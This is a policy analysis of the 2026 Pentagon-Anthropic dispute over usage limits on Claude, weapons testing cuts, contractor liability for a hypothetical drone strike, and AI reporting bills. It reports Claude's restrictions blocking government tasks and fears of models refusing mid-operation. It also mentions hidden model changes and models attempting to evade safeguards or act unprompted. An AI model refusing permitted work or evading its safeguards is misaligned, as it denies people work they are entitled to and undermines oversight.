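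Hegseth singled out the test office, which lost about two-thirds of its civilian positions while the department as a whole lost a tenth. A general campaign against waste does not explain that difference, but his stated views do. He regards testing as one of the things that delay weapons, and he has said he wants to take more risk in buying them. Not all Republicans shared his position. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy."

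On the public evidence, a political choice is the more likely explanation, and Hegseth could have made it however many suppliers there were. The number of competing suppliers still affects how much damage the choice does. When 25 companies fly small drones at Fort Benning, soldiers can compare the results without the test office's help. The Army has no rival product in use to compare with Palantir's Maven, so it needs an independent tester more in that case.

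## Limits on use set by AI suppliers

With fewer people in the Pentagon's test office, some of the resistance to using unreliable AI may have to come from the companies that make it. Weapons makers do not usually limit how the military uses their weapons, but makers of general-purpose AI models often sell them with a usage policy, a list of uses the customer agrees to avoid. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove such limits from its contracts, and Anthropic refused to give up the last two.

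### What the contract forbade

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with four model makers, and Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy. The Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

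These limits were written into Anthropic's policy, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what military users typed or shut off a model it had delivered. If an analyst had used Claude for forbidden surveillance, the company would have found out only if someone had told it.

Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, a limit that doesn't require anyone to monitor use. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

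### The demand for any lawful use

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

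Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening both to exclude Claude as a danger to national security and to compel its supply because it was essential.

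Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

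The formal designation followed in early March. The day after Hegseth signed it, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other firms.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors.

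The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that overly constrained models would shut down during important operations.

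The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary," while the law before Katsas covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

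On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed similar rulings before. The exclusion was probably still in force in early December.

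### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues mainly on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that decides what counts as "mass surveillance" also gets some say over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If missiles were approaching a base, there would be no time for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

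This argument holds only if the law contains suitable limits. For autonomous weapons, the most detailed rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or partly waive. Until Congress sets more of the limits, "any lawful use" leaves many of the decisions to the department that wants to use the weapon.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." It said its limits came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and he argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans.

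The argument that models are not reliable enough supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Even if a model could sort through millions of Americans' messages very accurately, people could still object that this violated their rights. Models also become more reliable, and under a usage policy the company that wrote the limit decides when its model is reliable enough.

Far more outsiders backed Anthropic in court than backed the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. But a supporter could oppose the punishment without thinking that suppliers should limit military use. Technology trade associations, for example, feared that the government could take similar action against their members without any findings or process.

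Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. The dispute was over whether it could take further action against a company that refused its terms.

### What it costs to replace a model

A model is easier to replace than the data platforms that tie the Pentagon to Palantir, because most models take in text and return text. Connecting a different model may require only a small code change. Most of the work comes afterwards, because the new model will respond to the same instructions a little differently.

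Suppose a contractor has built 20 applications on one model. Switching each application to a new model costs $10,000 for the new connection, $40,000 for rewriting instructions, $50,000 for a new security approval and $100,000 for experts to check 1,000 of the new model's answers at $100 each. The total is $200,000 per application, or $4 million for all 20, and half of it pays for testing.

In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A contractor with 20 applications to convert would have to finish one every nine days, and it could halve the cost by skipping the tests. A rushed replacement could therefore make the system less safe, even if the new model is as good as the old one.

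Some contractors had to rebuild products, according to the trade associations. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government later took a narrower view of the designation that Lin struck down. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports the government's position that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a national security system under a general license. But companies may avoid a blacklisted supplier even where the law lets them use it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

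The contract itself gave Anthropic little financial reason to give in, because it was worth at most $100 million a year on average and the company sells mainly to businesses and the public. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including the order to contractors, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. Another model maker deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon would now have to consider this larger loss as well.

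### How rivals weaken a refusal

One supplier's refusal prevents a use only if no other supplier agrees to supply it. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this chance.

| Other suppliers | Each refuses half the time | Each refuses 80% of the time | Each refuses 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
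| 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% | 27% |
| 7 | 99% | 79% | 52% |

With seven other suppliers, the Pentagon would probably find a willing one even if each decided independently and were 90 percent likely to refuse. In practice, suppliers watch one another. Anthropic's blacklisting may make them less willing to refuse, although the support Anthropic received could encourage some of them to refuse. Suppliers could have more influence by acting together, but an agreement to do so might violate antitrust law.

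### One supplier or eight

The Pentagon's complaint about a private veto is strongest when only one company makes a model good enough for military use. If that company forbids the model's use in autonomous weapons, the Pentagon must do without such a model in those weapons, spend years developing its own, or try to force the company to cooperate. If the company is right that the model is too unreliable for this use, its refusal could prevent a disaster. If it is wrong, troops may lack a defense they need because of a decision that no voter or court made.

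The same company could also use its power badly, by refusing to give testers its logs or threatening to withdraw the model to get a higher price. Or it could approve every use the Pentagon asked for. Market concentration makes a supplier's refusal effective, but it gives the supplier no particular reason to refuse the right things.

If eight companies sold interchangeable models and one refused to let its model be used in a weapon, a contractor like the one above could switch to another for $4 million. No single company could block the use, so the Pentagon would have little need to punish the one that refused. But the weapon would still use AI, and the replacement model might be no more reliable. Officials and members of Congress would at least learn from the refusal that the model's own maker considers it unfit for the job. That warning would be hard to dismiss if five of the eight companies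 gave it.

Having eight suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop a model that fails a test, but also to drop a company that raises a legitimate objection. Competition therefore strengthens independent testing while weakening the limits suppliers can set on use. The result is safer only if the Pentagon tests the replacement model.

The market in early 2026 lay somewhere between these two. Only Claude and xAI's Grok were publicly known to have approval for classified systems that March, although Hegseth spoke of many vendors. Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services for up to six more months, and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The eight agreements in May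 gave the Pentagon more choice, though the firms' models are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Why a refusal cannot replace a test

A supplier's refusal reflects its own judgment, based on evidence that outsiders usually cannot check. Anthropic cited its training and testing of Claude, but a company could also refuse a use because of its employees' convictions or its public image. And a usage policy is no evidence that a model does permitted work well. Anthropic's policy permitted intelligence analysis, where a mistake could also get the wrong person killed.

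An independent test can measure how often a model makes such mistakes, but not whether the military should do the task at all, so a highly accurate surveillance system would pass even if it should not be used.

Testing can also address part of the Pentagon's fear that a model will stop working mid-operation. Testers can give the model thousands of realistic military requests and count how many it refuses. If it refuses none of 300 requests, they can rule out a refusal rate above about 1 percent for requests of that kind. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new version of Claude before approving it, according to testimony from Anthropic that the government did not dispute. They gave it realistic prompts and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models.

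The government replied that a supplier could hide changes in a new model and tests would miss them. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If the Pentagon's tests cannot find a hidden change in Claude, they probably cannot find one in a model from a supplier that accepts every lawful use.

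## Who answers when a system fails

Testing cannot rule out every failure, so some faults will emerge only in combat. A hypothetical case shows who might have to answer for one. The Army has bought 400 attack drones at $50,000 each, or $20 million in total. The manufacturer designed them with investors' money and sells them as a commercial product. It sends out an update to the software that recognizes vehicles. Nine days later, in an allied country at war, a commander launches one of the drones against enemy armor. It hits an American truck parked beside a farmhouse, killing two soldiers and three members of the farmer's family. Investigators replay the sensor footage and find that the previous software would not have targeted the truck.

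### What the Army can do to the supplier

The Army can normally reject a product that does not meet the contract only before accepting delivery. After that, the standard terms of a fixed-price contract let it reverse its acceptance only for hidden defects, fraud, or mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud. The Army accepted these drones months ago, and the update arrived as a download. Unless the contract treats each update as a separate delivery, no official had a chance to refuse it.

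A warranty would probably get the Army corrected software and perhaps $50,000 for the lost drone. It would not pay for the truck, because the standard federal terms for commercial products have long excluded such consequential damages unless the supplier expressly promises to cover them. A supplier without competitors has little reason to make that promise.

If the drones keep failing, the Army can terminate the contract for default and charge the supplier the extra cost of buying replacements elsewhere. Suppose 100 drones remain undelivered and a rival sells a similar one for $60,000, which is $10,000 more than the contract price. The original supplier then owes $1 million. If no rival makes a similar drone, the Army has no replacement cost to charge and goes without the 100 drones.

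Courts have upheld such terminations. Law360's *High Court Denies Review Of Navy Contract Termination Suit* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear a contractor's challenge after the Navy ended a fixed-price contract over staffing failures. But a large supplier can contest one in court for years. The Navy canceled the A-12 attack aircraft in 1991, and the lawsuit lasted until 2014, when Boeing and General Dynamics settled for about $400 million in aircraft and credits. The government had demanded more than $1.3 billion.

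Officials can also give the company a poor performance rating, but this matters only if another company bids for the next contract. In serious cases they can exclude a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. An agency may make an exception for a compelling reason, which could include having no other supplier. Even when Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, he wanted its services for up to six more months.

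A fraud case depends less on the Pentagon's willingness to act, because the Justice Department brings cases under the False Claims Act. A company's own employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, but only if it knew that its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The government has a good case if the company certified tests that it never ran, but missing a fault after reasonable testing is not fraud.

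The government can also weaken a later fraud case by tolerating poor work. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a case can succeed only if the broken requirement mattered to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew that a supplier was skipping required tests and paid in full anyway, the supplier can argue that the tests did not matter. Officials are most likely to have paid anyway when they had no other supplier.

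These remedies therefore do little to deter a supplier from skipping tests unless the Pentagon can do without that supplier. They also compensate only the government.

### The soldiers' families

The families of the two soldiers cannot sue the Army. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred claims against the government for injuries that arise from military service. Each family would receive a $100,000 death payment and, if the soldier had full coverage, $500,000 in life insurance. They would have to sue the company to get more money or to make someone explain the failure in court.

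The main obstacle is a legal defense that the Supreme Court recognized after the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot. Boyle survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury ordered the manufacturer, whose Sikorsky division built the helicopter, to pay the father $725,000.

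In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. Government officials approved a design that was specified in reasonable detail.
2. The supplier built the equipment to match that design.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

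The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had already shielded the government from lawsuits over such decisions. If families could sue the supplier over the same decision, the supplier would raise its prices and the government would ultimately pay.

Lawsuits do more to discourage carelessness in a competitive market. A supplier without rivals can raise its prices to pass on nearly the whole cost of lawsuits. But if a competitor makes a safer drone and pays less for insurance, the careless supplier has to absorb some of that cost or lose sales.

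The third condition discourages suppliers from hiding dangers but does little to make them look for any. If a company tested its update in fog and saw it mistake trucks for tanks, the company would lose its protection unless it warned the Army, but it would have nothing to report if it had never run that test.

Judges and scholars still disagree about the basis for the decision. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that the Court was giving contractors a protection Congress had declined to enact. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, defends the result on a different ground, that the Constitution itself displaces state law in such cases.

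### Whether a privately designed drone qualifies

The drone company may have trouble meeting the first condition because it designed the drone before the Army ordered any. The Supreme Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer would not be protected. In another example, a buyer specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it, so the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules. A contract that requires a drone to recognize 95 percent of vehicles but leaves the method to the company is much like the air conditioner contract.

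In 2020 a federal judge in Florida rejected the government contractor defense in lawsuits over a military earplug, ruling that Aearo, a company later bought by 3M, had designed it without the military's direction or control. In 2023 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle claims by more than 200,000 people, most of them veterans or serving soldiers. It had settled the government's fraud allegations over the earplugs in 2018 for $9.1 million. The settlement with users was about 660 times as large, which suggests that private lawsuits can threaten a supplier far more than contract remedies.

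Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the government contractor defense covers commercial products. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit denied it to makers of asbestos insulation because they sold much the same product to the public. A year later the Third Circuit held that the defense was not limited to military products and could cover an ambulance built to government specifications.

The company could also argue that the government approved a design it did not write. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), an appeals court protected the maker of the F-16 fighter because the Air Force had discussed the design with the company at length. Another court decided in 1993 that the military had in effect approved a part by reordering it after learning of its problems. A start-up that changes its drone at soldiers' request might therefore earn protection for those changes. But in *Trevino v. General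 Dynamics* (1989), a case about five Navy divers who died in a submarine diving chamber, the court ruled that a government signature does not count as approval if it is only a "rubber stamp".

The update makes the company's position worse because, even if Army engineers examined the original software closely, they did not approve the version that chose the truck. This could change if the Pentagon enforces President Trump's June 2026 instruction that no company may materially modify a military AI system without the government's approval. If an official studied and approved an update, that would help the supplier meet the first condition. More careful government review could therefore prevent some accidents but make it harder for victims of the others to sue.

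A company that sells a finished product is probably more exposed to liability than a prime contractor that builds to detailed military specifications, but its exposure is still limited. The families would have to prove that the update was defective and caused the deaths, and much of the evidence might be classified. The Pentagon can also agree in a contract to cover a supplier's losses from unusually hazardous risks, in which case taxpayers would pay.

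### When the failure happens in combat

Until 2026 the company might have avoided the lawsuit simply because the strike happened in a war. Several appeals courts had blocked most claims against contractors working under military command in combat.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him and had let him check out tools that he used to make the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and suffered permanent brain injuries, sued Fluor. Six justices allowed the suit to continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue. They did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

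The ruling would help the families if the Army had told the drone company to test every update in fog and the company had not done so. It would help them less if the company could blame the commander's decision to launch, because the majority left room for courts to block claims that challenge the military's battlefield decisions. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, warned that such trials would lead to demands for secret documents and the questioning of commanders. That could easily happen here, since the company would want to show that the commander knew American trucks were nearby.

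The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* concludes that the decision weakens important defenses for contractors. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* said contractors would now have to show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy. The veterans' group VFW welcomed the ruling, saying it restored a way for injured soldiers to seek accountability. Congress could still reverse the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options including barring such suits, as Congress has done for atomic weapons testing, or making them easier to bring.

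### The farmer's claim

The farmer has fewer options. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and, separately, claims that arise from wartime combat. A second law lets the government pay foreigners for some damage by American forces, but not for combat damage. Commanders may offer condolence payments, for which Congress has allowed up to $3 million a year worldwide. These payments are voluntary, and the farmer cannot appeal if the military offers nothing.

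He could try to sue the company in an American court, where the government contractor defense would apply to his claim too. The court might have to apply the law of his country. In the Fluor case, Alito called working out Afghan law "a daunting task," and the majority replied that American courts had long decided cases under foreign law. To show that war does not bar every claim, the majority also cited an 1804 decision that made a Navy captain pay the owner of a neutral ship he had wrongly seized.

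Foreign civilians occasionally win in court. In 2024 a Virginia jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued in 2008 over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. The company appealed. Those men knew who had held them, but the farmer may never learn that software selected his yard, or whose software it was. The Pentagon has sharply cut back its work on assessing civilian harm, according to Toh and Ayoub, so it may not investigate thoroughly enough to tell him.

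### Responsibility inside the military

American policy holds people responsible for following the law of war, whatever weapon they use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires people to take appropriate care when they authorize, direct or operate one. The commander in this case could face charges if he knew that the drone confused trucks with tanks, or if he launched it without checking where American troops were. If he followed his training and used an approved weapon, he probably committed no crime.

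The operator is in a similar position. Toh and Ayoub write that operators are generally supposed to verify targets that AI proposes. If the operator approved the truck after a two-second look, investigators could blame him or whoever limited him to two seconds. If the drone chose its target after losing its radio link, he never had the chance to approve it.

The program office decided to install the update, perhaps with little testing. Because one portfolio manager now oversees both the buying and testing of smaller drones, a responsible official should be easier to identify, but that official might also control what others learn about the failure.

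Responsibility for a system's failure can be spread widely. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry blamed several factors, including the system's classification criteria, the Patriot crew's training, and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly.

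Legal scholars disagree about whether autonomous weapons create a new gap in accountability. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that they do, because commanders could not foresee what such weapons would do and manufacturers would be largely immune from liability. Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, had replied to earlier versions of this argument that a human still decides to use the weapon and can be held responsible for that decision. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), proposed making countries pay for serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault.

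Unintended deaths in war often go unpunished even when no AI is involved. An American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon punished nobody. Autonomy probably widens this accountability gap by involving people outside the chain of command, such as the engineers who retrained the model.

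Current policy is clearest about approving and using a new weapon. It is much less clear about who decides whether an update needs new tests, who must tell commanders what has changed, and who answers for a fault that appears only when two companies' products work together.

On June 2, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that would address part of this problem. According to Defense One (2026), it would require the Pentagon to identify the accountable human decision-maker, or the chain of accountability, when it uses AI in high-consequence operations. Gillibrand's office says an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would also have to give written approval before AI is deployed for lethal targeting. If the system were updated a year after that approval, the approval would not settle who answers for the update.

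### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill about what suppliers must report. Its title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, reflects its focus on espionage and sabotage. As described by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more that also meet certain other criteria. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would then have to:

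- describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves
- certify at least every 90 days that this and other required information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem is material

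The bill was still a proposal on October 8, and no vote on it was publicly known by early December. Its sponsors could try to add it to the annual defense authorization act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of that act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a weaker proposal, which would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats that companies could ignore (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

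Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon would learn about stolen models, tampering with training data, a model's attempts to evade its safeguards, and its unprompted actions. A buyer could hardly discover these problems from outside. The certifications would also give the government a stronger fraud case against a company that lied. A company that reported a danger promptly would have evidence that it had met the third condition of the government contractor defense, which gives it another reason to report.

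The imagined drone company would not have to report, because its $20 million contract is below the threshold. Most of the 11 companies that were to share up to $150 million in small drone orders would probably fall below it too. Anduril's duty to report could depend on whether the Pentagon counts the $20 billion ceiling on its Army agreement or individual orders, the first of which was for $87 million.

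Even a covered company might report a problem too late. Suppose its engineers first see the updated software confuse trucks with tanks on day three, the drone hits the truck on day nine, and the company decides on day ten that the problem is material. It would have until day 17 to report it. If the engineers never noticed the confusion, the company would have nothing to report before the strike. The seven-day rule helps most when a company already tests thoroughly and is honest about what counts as material.

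The Banks-Gillibrand bill also concerns suppliers' failures, so it would miss a program office that skipped a test or a commander who misused a good weapon. Another proposal, described in Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, might catch more of these. It would cover weaknesses that create safety risks or could materially affect a mission. Soldiers, civilian employees, and contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected disclosures, so an operator who saw a drone turn toward the wrong truck in training could report it without waiting for the company. Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, the company's report would go to the Pentagon, which would have to decide whether to ground a drone it might be unable to replace.
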